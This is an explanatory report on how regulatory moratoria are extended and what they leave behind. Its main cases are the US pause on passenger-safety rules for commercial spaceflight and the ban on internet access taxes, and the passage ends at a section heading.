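# How regulatory moratoria on emerging technologies get extended and what they leave behind

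## What a regulatory moratorium is and how it is renewed

A regulatory moratorium is a time-limited legal bar on making, enforcing or applying a rule, tax or permission. Governments have often used moratoria when a technology was new and its effects were uncertain. The US Congress has barred most passenger-safety rules for commercial spaceflight since 2004. In 1998 it barred states from introducing taxes on internet access, initially for three years. From 1998 until 2026, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) committed not to charge customs duties on digital transmissions. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers proposed, and in some places adopted, similar pauses for artificial intelligence.

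### Two kinds of pause

The word "moratorium" covers two measures with opposite effects. A pause on rules lets an activity continue while barring governments from regulating or taxing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, works under such a pause. The agency states on its *Human Space Flight* page that federal law prohibits it from regulating the safety of the people on board, a prohibition that expires on January 1, 2028. A pause on the technology stops the activity itself while officials prepare rules or gather evidence. In 1990 the European Community imposed one on bovine somatotropin, a growth hormone that raises the milk yield of dairy cows, by barring its sale and use for a fixed period. People also use the word for voluntary halts with no legal force, such as the one that molecular biologists called in 1974 on some experiments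 with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms).

A permanent exemption is one of three arrangements that resemble a moratorium, but it has no expiry date, so its supporters never have to seek renewal. A moratorium can become a permanent exemption and keep its old name. Congress made the bar on internet access taxes permanent in 2016, for example, but *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, still calls it a moratorium.

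A delayed start date postpones a rule but lets officials write it in the meantime. The 2004 spaceflight law, for example, let the Secretary of Transportation set medical and training requirements for passengers, but none could take effect for three years. Any rules written during such a delay take effect when it ends, whereas a pause on rulemaking may end with no rules ready.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. The regulator chooses which firms to admit, usually limits the size of the trial, and monitors the results. A moratorium applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not a regulator monitors them.

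### The parts of a moratorium

Most elements of a moratorium appear together in one section of the U.S. Code, *License applications and requirements*, which governs commercial launches and contains the spaceflight moratorium. That moratorium covers only rules that regulate the design or operation of vehicles carrying people for pay in order to protect those on board. The Secretary of Transportation, whose powers the FAA exercises, keeps full authority to protect the public on the ground, property, and national security.

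Within that scope, the Secretary may still restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed commercial flight, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of one. The rule must come with a description of the incident. In effect, the law is a binding but partial ban on rulemaking that allows safety rules only after such an incident.

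The expiry date, or sunset, is the date on which a temporary law ends unless somebody renews it. The default outcome is what happens legally if nobody acts before then. For spaceflight, the default is that from January 1, 2028 the Secretary may propose safety rules without waiting for an accident or a near miss, though the FAA would still have to draft, publish and defend any rule. The lapse of the WTO moratorium in March 2026 also left governments free to act, in this case by imposing duties on digital transmissions. But the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, observed in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) that countries were unlikely to start at once because the duties are hard to collect in practice. Other defaults have a greater effect. If a legislature has suspended an existing rule, the rule revives on the day the suspension ends,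 and if it has suspended a product, sellers may regain the right to market it.

Whether a law continues or lapses by default matters because passing any law is hard. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that the difference is large because the side that needs a new vote has to get it through the legislature. He recalls a debate in the first US Congress in which Elbridge Gerry warned that, without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block a law's repeal. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters must assemble a majority again to keep it, and the president or a single chamber can block the renewal.

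A grandfather clause lets rules that were in force before a moratorium continue. The internet tax law of 1998 had one for states that already taxed internet access and collected the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covered 13 states at first and seven by 2016. When Congress made the moratorium permanent, it set the grandfather clause to end on June 30, 2020, so that the moratorium would eventually apply to the exempt states too.

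Finally, a moratorium may carry duties to study or report, which connect the pause to the evidence meant to justify it. The internet tax law created an advisory commission, and its 2004 renewal ordered the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the effects on state revenue and the spread of broadband. The spaceflight law calls its pause a "learning period", a term for a pause on rules justified by the experience it is meant to produce. Amendments in 2015 required regular reports on voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards agreed through an industry standards body that nobody is legally required to follow. They also required two reports with plans for a transition to a new safety framework, and an independent review of whether industry and government were ready for it.

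Extending the pause does not necessarily extend these duties. The last assessment that the U.S. Code section requires is the independent review, which was due at the end of 2022. Congress has since moved the expiry date five times without changing anything else in the section, so the pause now runs five years past the review's due date.

### How a moratorium is renewed

In the United States, extending a moratorium requires a new law. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The text can be very short. The latest spaceflight extension, in December 2024, only replaced "January 1, 2025" with "January 1, 2028".

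Legislators can extend a moratorium through a separate bill. Congress did this in 2001, when it first renewed the internet tax moratorium with an act that added about two years and changed nothing else. A separate bill needs its own time on the legislative calendar, and members vote on the extension alone. Legislators can also attach the extension to a must-pass bill, one they can hardly refuse. According to the U.S. Senate's glossary, the standard example is the annual bills that fund the government, and such bills often attract "riders", or provisions on unrelated subjects. The 2024 spaceflight extension was a rider in the annual defence policy act, so members who objected to it could vote against it only by voting against the whole act.

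Must-pass bills also carry stopgap extensions, which renew a moratorium for days or months and postpone the decision about its future. In December 2015 Congress renewed the internet tax moratorium for 11 days. Extensions that short are timed to budget negotiations and are too brief for anyone to learn anything about internet taxes.

In the classic argument for expiry dates, Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time. He wrote that the limit would oblige legislators to deliberate again and vote openly before their constituents. Gersen builds on this argument, claiming that temporary laws bring more and better information into lawmaking, though he concedes that they may be easier to pass in the first place and that renewal debates may be less thorough. Kysar (2011) denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better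 information or more flexibility. Hamilton's argument assumes that legislators vote on the question itself, but a rider in a spending or defence bill removes that vote, so there is much less reason to expect deliberation.

International bodies that work by consensus pose a different obstacle. According to *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025), WTO members have reached consensus if nobody present at the meeting formally objects. Silence and absence both count as agreement, but any one of the 166 members can stop a decision by objecting. The treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever held one because they value the protection that consensus gives to small states. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, governments were expected to object only when a vital national interest was at stake. Van den Bossche writes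 that this restraint has weakened so much that members block decisions over unrelated grievances.

This combination makes a temporary measure precarious, because a single member can end it by blocking its renewal. A permanent commitment would survive that member's objection, since ending it would also require consensus. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reported in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members at the March 2026 conference supported extending the customs moratorium to the end of 2030, and that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. The United States had campaigned for the moratorium, so this account comes from an interested party. Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributed the stalemate to a dispute over the length of the extension. On either account, the moratorium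 expired by default although few governments at the conference had opposed renewing it.

### The case for waiting

The usual reason for a pause is that nobody yet knows enough about the technology. The best-known statement of this problem comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but cannot foresee its harmful consequences well enough to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

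Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but cities, industries and habits had grown up around the car. Change becomes difficult partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The difficulty is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasises the constituencies that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it unchanged.

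The dilemma can be used to support either kind of pause. People who worry most about how little is known early on will favour a pause on rules, because rules written too soon may address the wrong dangers. They would have officials let the activity proceed and regulate it once there is experience to go on. The spaceflight pause partly fits this reasoning, although the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* also gives a plainer motive, to let a young industry develop with fewer potential regulatory burdens. Those more concerned that a technology will become hard to change will want to restrain it early, while that is still easy. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post critical of early regulation, cites the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who prefers "upstream"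 management to rules introduced after a technology has become entrenched. The post treats his position as basically a restatement of Collingridge.

Each choice has a drawback that follows from the dilemma. A pause on rules can produce evidence from real use, but the industry grows in the meantime, and so does resistance to acting on that evidence. A pause on the technology keeps it easy to change but rules out the evidence that only widespread use would supply, so people have to learn from laboratories, small trials or experience in other countries.

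Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense, and keeping several technical options open. He did not recommend either kind of pause as a general answer. An expiry date follows his advice only in part. It fixes an occasion for correction in advance, but it cannot reveal a mistake that nobody is looking for, and it does not stop correction from becoming more expensive while the pause runs. Croy adds that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate early on how much of it is worth buying. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced the monitoring of exhaust fumes. Choosing the length of a moratorium presents the same problem. Congress first set the internet tax moratorium at three years and the spaceflight moratorium at eight, but it could not have known how long the relevant learning would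 take in either case.

The dilemma is also less absolute than its wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. Control was easiest where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. Complex systems such as civil aviation also have a good record, because their operators built precaution into equipment, procedures and training. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. Ignorance is therefore a stronger reason for delay in some fields than in others, and a legislature that cites it should be able to specify what is unknown.

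That suggests three questions to ask about any moratorium. The first is how it continued or ended, whether by a vote on the question, by a rider, or by default. The second is what anyone learned while it ran, and whether the people deciding on renewal used that knowledge. The third is what remained afterwards in law, in institutions, and in the habits of the industry and its regulators.

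## Commercial spaceflight: passenger safety rules on hold since 2004

In June 2004 Scaled Composites became the first private aerospace firm to send a person into space when it launched SpaceShipOne. A House committee reported to Congress that a number of applicants wanted licences to launch people, but that no US statute identified which federal body should regulate such flights.

The *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, passed that December, gave the Secretary of Transportation, and through the Secretary the FAA, power to regulate the design and operation of launch vehicles to protect the people on board. It also suspended most of that power for eight years, which became known as the learning period. Congress wrote in the Act's findings that space travel is "inherently risky" and that the industry's future would depend on continually improving its safety. It wanted rules to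 evolve as the industry matured, so that they would neither stifle the technology nor expose people to avoidable risks. The learning period took no existing protection away from passengers, because the FAA had no clear authority over their safety before the Act.

### Disclosure in place of certification

During the learning period, the FAA cannot require an escape system, for example, simply because it would make passengers safer. The agency can still regulate to protect the public, and it treats the crew as part of the system that keeps a flight from endangering others, so it has rules on crew qualifications, medical screening and life support. Companies must also train passengers to respond to emergencies. If a launch causes a serious or fatal injury, the Secretary may suspend the company's licence on finding that further flights would probably cause more.

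Spaceflight passengers are protected mainly by informed consent. In commercial aviation, the FAA regulates how manufacturers design aircraft and how airlines operate them, so passengers can rely on the agency's judgement. A spaceflight company must instead describe the risks of launch and re-entry in writing, including the safety record of that type of vehicle. Before it accepts any money, it must also state in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The Secretary must give passengers any relevant information about risk that the department gathered when it set the company's insurance requirements. The passenger then signs a consent form and a waiver of claims, which is part of the separate system of government cover for launch liability. Crew members must receive the notice about certification before they sign their contracts.

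Informed consent works best when someone knows the risk. The first passengers on a new vehicle learn that the government has not certified it as safe, but they don't learn how dangerous it is, because it has little or no safety record.

### Nine extensions

The Act set the first expiry date at eight years after enactment, or December 23, 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) gives October 1, 2012, but the Act contains no such date. Congress replaced the deadline in February 2012 and has moved it eight more times.

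| Signed | Law | Type of bill | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2012 | FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 (P.L. 112-95) | Multi-year aviation act | October 1, 2015 |
| September 30, 2015 | Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2015 (P.L. 114-55) | Aviation stopgap | April 1, 2016 |
| November 25, 2015 | U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act (P.L. 114-90) | Commercial space act | October 1, 2023 |
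| September 30, 2023 | Continuing Appropriations Act, 2024 and Other Extensions Act (P.L. 118-15) | Stopgap spending act | January 1, 2024 |
| December 26, 2023 | Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2023, Part II (P.L. 118-34) | Aviation stopgap | March 9, 2024 |
| March 8, 2024 | Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2024 (P.L. 118-41) | Aviation stopgap | May 11, 2024 |
| May 10, 2024 | Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2024, Part II (P.L. 118-60) | Aviation stopgap | May 18, 2024 |
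| May 16, 2024 | FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 (P.L. 118-63) | Multi-year aviation act | January 1, 2025 |
| December 23, 2024 | Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (P.L. 118-159) | Annual defence policy act | January 1, 2028 |

The amendment notes in the U.S. Code cover eight of the nine extensions. They omit the one-week extension in Congress' *Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2024, Part II* (2024), which did not change the Code's wording. Congress instead listed several provisions, including the learning period, and directed readers to apply each as if it said May 18 rather than May 11. Congress has extended the learning period six times since September 2023 but rewrote the date in the Code only five times. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 list omits three extensions, one from September 2015 and two from May 2024, and attributes the September 2023 extension to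 a later spending act.

The nine extensions left no gaps, so the learning period has never lapsed. But presidents signed five of them with two days or less to spare.

Congress has extended the pause nine times. Eight of the extensions were part of aviation, spending or defence bills. The other was in the act of November 2015, which was mainly about commercial space and was the only one to add new duties to study and report. If the pause ends on its current expiry date, it will have lasted 23 years, almost three times the period that Congress chose in 2004.

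The defence act of December 2024 changed only the end date of the learning period. Bills that dealt with the period more fully did not become law. Two House bills of 2023 would have extended it to October 1, 2031, according to a brief by the Congressional Research Service (2025). One of them, which the House science committee approved, would also have required the FAA to keep reporting on industry standards until 2031. A Senate bill before Congress in March 2024 would have extended the learning period by five years and required the Secretary of Transportation to "meaningfully participate" in developing standards.

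### The accident exception and SpaceShipTwo

During the learning period, the FAA may write a passenger-safety rule only in response to a serious accident or near miss. As of May 2025, the Congressional Research Service had counted one event that met this test, the breakup of SpaceShipTwo during a test flight over California on October 31, 2014. One pilot died and the other was injured. Scaled Composites had built the craft for Virgin Galactic to make suborbital flights, which reach space and return without circling the Earth.

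The FAA wrote no rule afterwards. The exception allowed it to write one but did not require it to. The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend new regulations. It found that the co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early, and that Scaled Composites had not protected against that kind of single human error.

The exception's wording also meant that the FAA could have restricted only the feature or practice that failed. The broader lesson of the crash was that companies should protect their vehicles against single human errors, but the FAA could not have required this of every company, because no other company's design had yet hurt anyone that way.

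The exception also excludes failures of uncrewed rockets, even if the same model carries passengers on other flights, because the U.S. Code limits it to events during a "commercial human space flight". The Congressional Research Service noted in November 2026 that several uncrewed commercial launches had failed in the past decade. Engineers may learn a great deal from such failures, but the FAA cannot base a passenger-safety rule on them while the learning period lasts.

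### What 36 flights can establish

The SpaceShipTwo crash was the only catastrophic failure, meaning an accident that kills or seriously injures someone on board, in 36 commercial suborbital flights with people through spring 2025. The Congressional Research Service calculates a failure rate of 2.8% from these figures, but this is a very uncertain estimate of the underlying risk.

Suppose that every flight has the same chance of failure, *p*, and that one flight's outcome does not affect another's. A standard method then gives the range of values of *p* that fit one failure in 36 flights. At the bottom of the range, *p* is so low that even one failure would have been surprising, with a chance of only 2.5%:

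1 − (1 − *p*)³⁶ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.07%.

At the top, *p* is so high that getting away with one failure or none would have been equally surprising:

(1 − *p*)³⁶ + 36*p*(1 − *p*)³⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 14.5%.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 7. Even this range relies on a generous reading of the data, because it pools test flights with passenger flights and treats different vehicles as one.

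NASA, the US space agency, requires any company that wants to carry its astronauts to orbit to show that its design has a risk of losing the crew no greater than 1 in 270, or 0.37%. Engineers estimate this risk by modelling how a spacecraft's parts and procedures might fail, because too few flights have taken place to measure it. The threshold is well inside the interval for suborbital flights. If suborbital craft met it exactly, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 36 flights would still be about one in eight. The crash is therefore not enough to establish whether suborbital craft are more dangerous than NASA would accept.

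Commercial orbital flights have had no catastrophic failure, but there had been only about 15 by May 2025, and a clean record that short is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. US airlines, by comparison, had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023.

More experience will not narrow the range quickly. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 270, companies would need about 810 flights in a row without a death or serious injury. They made 27 flights with people between January 2021 and June 2024. At that pace, 810 flights would take more than a century, so no plausible extension of the learning period would be long enough to gather that evidence. Engineers can still learn from a few dozen flights about faulty parts, near misses and procedures that confuse a pilot, but the rest of the industry and the FAA benefit only if companies share what they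 find.

### Readiness indicators without targets

The reports that Congress ordered in 2015 to show when industry and government would be ready for regulation came late. The FAA was required to give Congress a set of readiness metrics by August 2016 and delivered them in 2017. Its first transition plan was due in March 2018 and arrived in February 2019. The second was due in March 2022, and the FAA submitted it on September 29, 2023, two days before the learning period was to expire. In that plan, the FAA declared that both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The next day, the president signed a stopgap spending act that extended the learning period again, so legislators can hardly have weighed the FAA's conclusion before they voted.

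The 2017 metrics came in three groups. The first concerned why people were flying, how many companies there were, and how safe their operations appeared. The FAA proposed to look, for example, at whether insurers were willing to cover the flights and whether companies had trouble attracting customers. The second concerned the industry's own safety work, including voluntary reporting of problems, consensus standards, and checks on whether companies followed them. The third concerned the Department of Transportation's expertise and legal authority.

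Nearly all these indicators begin with the words "the extent to which", and none sets a threshold for readiness. One indicator of the department's readiness to leave the learning period was the "status of the learning period" itself, so the department could not fully meet the test while Congress kept extending the pause. The FAA said it had deliberately avoided pass/fail criteria to give Congress "maximum flexibility". Without such criteria, anyone could draw the conclusion they preferred from the same indicators.

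The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the independent review. Its researchers read the available literature and, during 2022, interviewed people from government, industry and standards bodies. In *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that many of the FAA's metrics were too poorly defined to be measured or given targets. Much of the necessary data belonged to companies that treated it as proprietary. Interviewees struggled to identify a clear threshold for ending the learning period, and most doubted that a single threshold made sense. They thought some parts of the industry might be ready for rules while others were not.

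Ligor and colleagues concluded that readiness depended not only on metrics but also on how well the parties understood the regulatory process, how predictable, costly and politically acceptable future rules would be, and whether those rules could support both safety and new technology. Some of the judgement was about values, such as how much risk individuals and companies should each bear. Congress had asked for a technical assessment of readiness, but the reviewers' conclusions implied that such an assessment could not settle the question.

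### Slow progress on voluntary standards

Congress expected voluntary consensus standards to be the main product of the learning period after 2015. Standards bodies have published some that relate to passenger safety, but Ligor and colleagues found that the industry as a whole had not adopted any single set. Each company had its own safety practices, which might or might not draw on the published standards. The researchers could not examine those practices directly because the companies kept them confidential.

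The FAA also described progress in 2023 as "not as advanced as expected", and the Government Accountability Office called it slow a year later. Even the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), through which companies advised the FAA, described the use of published standards as "minimal". Seven and a half years after Congress ordered work on standards, nobody was yet measuring whether companies used them. In a working group report, COMSTAC (2023) argued that the industry needed a way to measure how far companies applied the standards, which would also help to show whether the standards improved safety.

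The Congressional Research Service reports several explanations. Companies fear that sharing accident and safety data will help competitors. Federal law protects safety information that airlines volunteer to the government, but space companies have no equivalent protection. The vehicles also differ greatly, which makes common standards harder to write.

The FAA has tried to fill part of the gap with voluntary recommended practices. It updated them in September 2023, hoping that standards bodies would build on them. The document covers subjects as recent as cybersecurity, but the FAA lists medical limits for passengers and exposure to ionising radiation among its "notable omissions".

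### The case for expiry and the case for extension

Most of the parties accept that regulation will come eventually, but they disagree about when that should happen and how to tell that the time is right.

The FAA argued in 2023 that the industry had grown enough for rules. Companies flew people 15 times between 2004 and the end of 2020, and 27 times in the next three and a half years. The agency promised to regulate "only to the extent necessary" and to write performance-based rules, which set the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. It also answered the argument about standards by suggesting that the absence of rules might be one reason there were so few, since companies had no requirements to meet and therefore little need to agree on how to meet them.

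Ligor and colleagues similarly recommended letting the learning period expire, continuing work on standards, setting up committees to gather industry advice, and giving the FAA more resources. They did not recommend a particular rule or a date for one. The FAA commissioned and paid for their study. Like any agency, it has an interest in its own authority, though the law also requires it to promote the space industry.

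But the operators on COMSTAC, including every company then flying people from the United States, "unanimously" called the learning period crucial. The committee wrote that the industry would not be ready for rules until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". Bill Gerstenmaier, a senior executive at SpaceX, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2023 that premature rules risked "freezing the industry at an early stage" and slowing the technologies that would make flights safer. He added that the FAA was already overwhelmed by its main job of licensing launches, and that writing passenger rules would divert staff and delay everyone.

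Performance-based rules partly address the worry about freezing designs, because a company can redesign its vehicle as long as it meets the acceptable level of risk. A rule that specifies a type of escape system may not allow this. But the companies and the FAA would still have to agree on how to demonstrate a level of risk that they cannot measure from flights. NASA's approach shows that engineers can do this by analysis, but NASA is a demanding customer with a large staff of its own. It is less certain that the FAA could do it for several different suborbital designs.

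The Government Accountability Office independently found that the FAA's space office had trouble filling posts and regularly had fewer staff than it was allowed. Operators saw the staff shortage as a reason to extend the pause, but RAND's researchers asked Congress to pay for the staff instead. The researchers were less persuaded by the complaint that rules would force companies to reveal trade secrets, and found no quantifiable evidence for it.

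Supporters of an extension also argue that companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid accidents, because a single disaster could scare customers away from the whole industry. RAND's researchers agreed, but noted that new entrants may lack the knowledge to act on this incentive, that safety measures cost money, and that companies hesitate to share what they learn from mishaps. The incentive may therefore work better for experienced companies than for new ones.

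The evidence on the central claim, that more time would produce standards and shared knowledge, favours ending the pause. Ligor and colleagues did not find that the moratorium had supported standards, metrics or readiness for regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FAA's rival claim, that rules would speed up the work, remains unproven because nobody has tried it in this industry. Fifty-one flights in about two decades also provide little experience on which to base standards of any kind. But COMSTAC's condition that regulation wait for routine flights, which may be decades away, would make the pause close to a permanent exemption that Congress has to renew from time to time.

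### The rulemaking committee

In April 2023 the FAA took the first formal step towards rules by chartering a committee of industry representatives and other experts. It could do this during the learning period because the 2015 amendments allow it to discuss possible rules with companies before proposing any. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* page, the committee was to provide consensus information, concerns and recommendations. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Membership List* (2023) shows that an FAA official and an executive of Axiom Space, a company developing a private space station, led the committee jointly. Virgin Galactic, Boeing and Sierra Space also had seats.

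The FAA estimated that publishing a final rule would take about five years from the committee's start in 2023, which pointed to 2028. The committee would report first, and the FAA would then draft a proposal, invite comments and publish the final rule. In its report to Congress that September, the FAA set a target of about 18 months for the committee's work. The committee took two years, finishing in April 2025. By then, Congress had already moved the earliest date for a proposal to January 2028.

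The committee gave the FAA less support than it might have hoped for. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the committee saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework" because the industry "remains in an early development phase". It disputed the criticism that standards were developing slowly, suggesting that their pace matched the industry's minimal growth. It shared the operators' doubts about the FAA's resources and recommended a new list of readiness indicators and a permanent advisory body. Companies that the rules would bind played a large part in these conclusions. Even so, both RAND and the FAA had chosen the committee as the channel for industry advice, and a future FAA proposal will have to address its conclusions.

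### The position in late 2026

The committee's findings were still unpublished in May 2025, but the FAA's website now lists them as the *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (SpARC 460) Recommendation Report*. The rulemaking committee ended when it delivered the report, and in 2025 the FAA terminated COMSTAC, which might have carried the work forward. The agency therefore has no formal committee for taking industry advice, although the law on standards still requires the Secretary to work with COMSTAC or a successor.

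Congress has not decided whether to extend the moratorium again or let it lapse on January 1, 2028. The Congressional Research Service's brief of November 17, 2026 presents both options as open and names no pending bill for either. Recent practice suggests that a proposal could appear late and as part of a larger bill. The deadline falls just after the weeks when Congress often completes the annual defence policy act, which it used for the 2024 extension.

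Meanwhile, the FAA is rewriting other launch rules. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reported proposals on flight-abort requirements and re-entry risks, with a broader overhaul of licensing to follow in 2027. According to *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026), the agency is taking comments until December 9 on changes to how operators show they have guarded against accidents with multiple casualties. These subjects fall under the FAA's existing authority to protect the public. The agency could not add general passenger-safety rules to this round or to the 2027 overhaul, because the learning period covers both.

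The overhaul may still affect passengers indirectly, through the FAA's workload. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, the US Department of Transportation announced a hiring push, but its stated purpose is to license launches and re-entries faster.

If Congress lets the moratorium expire in January 2028, passengers will not gain new protection right away. The FAA estimated that a rule would take five years, including the committee's work. That work is finished, so about three years of drafting, consultation and revision would remain. A final rule could then appear around the start of 2031, or later if the agency consulted the industry again. Until then, companies would keep flying passengers under informed consent.

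## US internet access taxes: from a three-year pause to a permanent ban

Congress has kept the spaceflight learning period temporary for more than two decades, but it made the pause on internet taxes permanent after starting with a three-year term and renewing it repeatedly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Taxation*, the Internet Tax Freedom Act became law on October 21, 1998, as one title of a large emergency spending act. The Senate Finance Committee (1998) had approved a two-year version that July.

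### What the Act barred and what it left alone

The *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) bars states, counties and cities from imposing two kinds of tax. The first is a tax on internet access, which in practice means sales tax on the monthly payment to an internet provider. The ban applies whether a government taxes the customer or the provider. If a provider bundles access with telephone or television, the access part stays tax-free only if the provider can reasonably separate it from the rest. The Government Accountability Office concluded that states could still tax what providers themselves buy, such as leased capacity on a fibre line.

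The Act also bars "multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". A tax is multiple if two states, or two counties, tax the same transaction and neither gives credit for tax paid to the other. A state, a county and a city may still each charge sales tax on one purchase. A tax is discriminatory if it falls more heavily on something sold online than on the same or a similar thing sold another way, so a state may not tax a book more heavily on a bookshop's website than at its counter.

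People often confuse the Act with the rules on sales tax for online purchases, because for years many online shoppers paid none. They paid none mainly because of *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision that a state could not make a retailer collect its sales tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there. Buyers were supposed to pay the tax to their state themselves, but few did. The Supreme Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in 2018, and states then began to require distant sellers to collect the tax, while the Internet Tax Freedom Act was still in force. The Act also did not cover customs duties on digital transmissions, which WTO members paused separately in 1998.

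The Act lists circumstances in which a computer server does not connect a seller to a state for tax purposes. Some retailers put their online business into separate subsidiaries and cited that list to argue that the subsidiaries had no duty to collect sales tax. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that critics called this an abuse of the Act's definition.

### Eight renewals and two lapses

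| Enacted | Law | Type of bill | Time added | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act (P.L. 107-75) | Separate act | About 2 years | November 1, 2003 |
| December 2004 | Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act (P.L. 108-435) | Separate act | 4 years, backdated | November 1, 2007 |
| October 2007 | Internet Tax Freedom Act Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-108) | Separate act | 7 years | November 1, 2014 |
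| September 2014 | Continuing appropriations resolution (P.L. 113-164) | Stopgap spending act | 40 days | December 11, 2014 |
| December 2014 | Consolidated and Further Continuing Appropriations Act (P.L. 113-235) | Annual spending act | Nearly 10 months | October 1, 2015 |
| September 2015 | Continuing Appropriations Act, 2016 (P.L. 114-53) | Stopgap spending act | 71 days | December 11, 2015 |
| December 2015 | P.L. 114-100 | Stopgap spending act | 11 days | December 22, 2015 |
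| December 2015 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016 (P.L. 114-113) | Annual spending act | About 9 months | October 1, 2016 |
| February 2016 | Trade Facilitation and Trade Enforcement Act of 2015 (P.L. 114-125) | Trade and customs act | Permanent | None |

The Congressional Research Service counts eight temporary renewals, excluding some spending acts that lasted only a few days each. Congress passed those acts in December 2014 and December 2015 while it finished its budgets.

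Unlike the spaceflight pause, the moratorium on internet access taxes lapsed twice. The Act set the first expiry at three years after enactment, or October 21, 2001, though the Congressional Research Service gives the date as October 1. Congress renewed the moratorium on November 28, about five weeks late. The renewal changed only the end date, so the amended Act showed a continuous moratorium from the original start date.

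The second lapse was much longer, from November 1, 2003 until December 3, 2004. Congress then amended the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* so that the ban covered a period "beginning November 1, 2003", the day the old one had ended. States that had introduced an access tax during those 13 months gained no lasting right to keep it. Backdating a renewal weakens the effect of a moratorium's expiry. In principle, states were free to tax from the day the moratorium lapsed, but any state that expected Congress to act would have hesitated to budget for revenue it might not be able to keep.

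Congress also changed how it renewed the moratorium. It passed the first three renewals as separate acts and used two of them, in 2004 and 2007, to revise the substance of the law. From September 2014 it attached the renewals to spending acts, extending the moratorium five times in about 15 months and changing only the expiration date. The spaceflight pause shows the same pattern, since the only extension that added new duties was in an act about commercial space.

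The permanent ban also passed as a rider, in a law mainly about trade and customs enforcement that the president signed on February 24, 2016. Taxgirl's *Congress makes internet access tax ban permanent* (2016), a post on a tax blog, reproduces the provision, a few lines that delete the words "during the period beginning November 1, 2003, and ending October 1, 2015". The moratorium already ran to October 2016, but the renewals of 2015 had not changed the date in the Act itself.

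### How the states with existing taxes lost them

The grandfather clause let a state keep its access tax if it had generally imposed and actually enforced the tax before October 1, 1998. Buchalter's *Congress Debates Moratorium on Internet Taxation* counted 10 qualifying states, while the Congressional Research Service counted 13. By 2016, seven still claimed to collect the tax: Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin.

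The number of grandfathered states could only fall, because a state without a tax in 1998 could never join the group and the 2007 amendments withdrew protection from any state that had voluntarily repealed its tax since then. Some House members had wanted to end the exception much sooner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Internet Nondiscrimination Act of 2000* (2000) describes a committee bill that would have extended the moratorium to October 2006 and dropped the grandfather clause, but the bill did not become law.

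According to a 2014 survey reported by the publisher Tax Analysts, the remaining states collected a combined $563 million a year in access taxes under the clause. Congress made the ban permanent immediately everywhere else but let these states keep collecting until June 30, 2020, which gave them more than four years to replace the money. North Dakota had already voted in 2015 to end its tax in mid-2017, so it did not need the full period.

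### What Congress asked for and what it got

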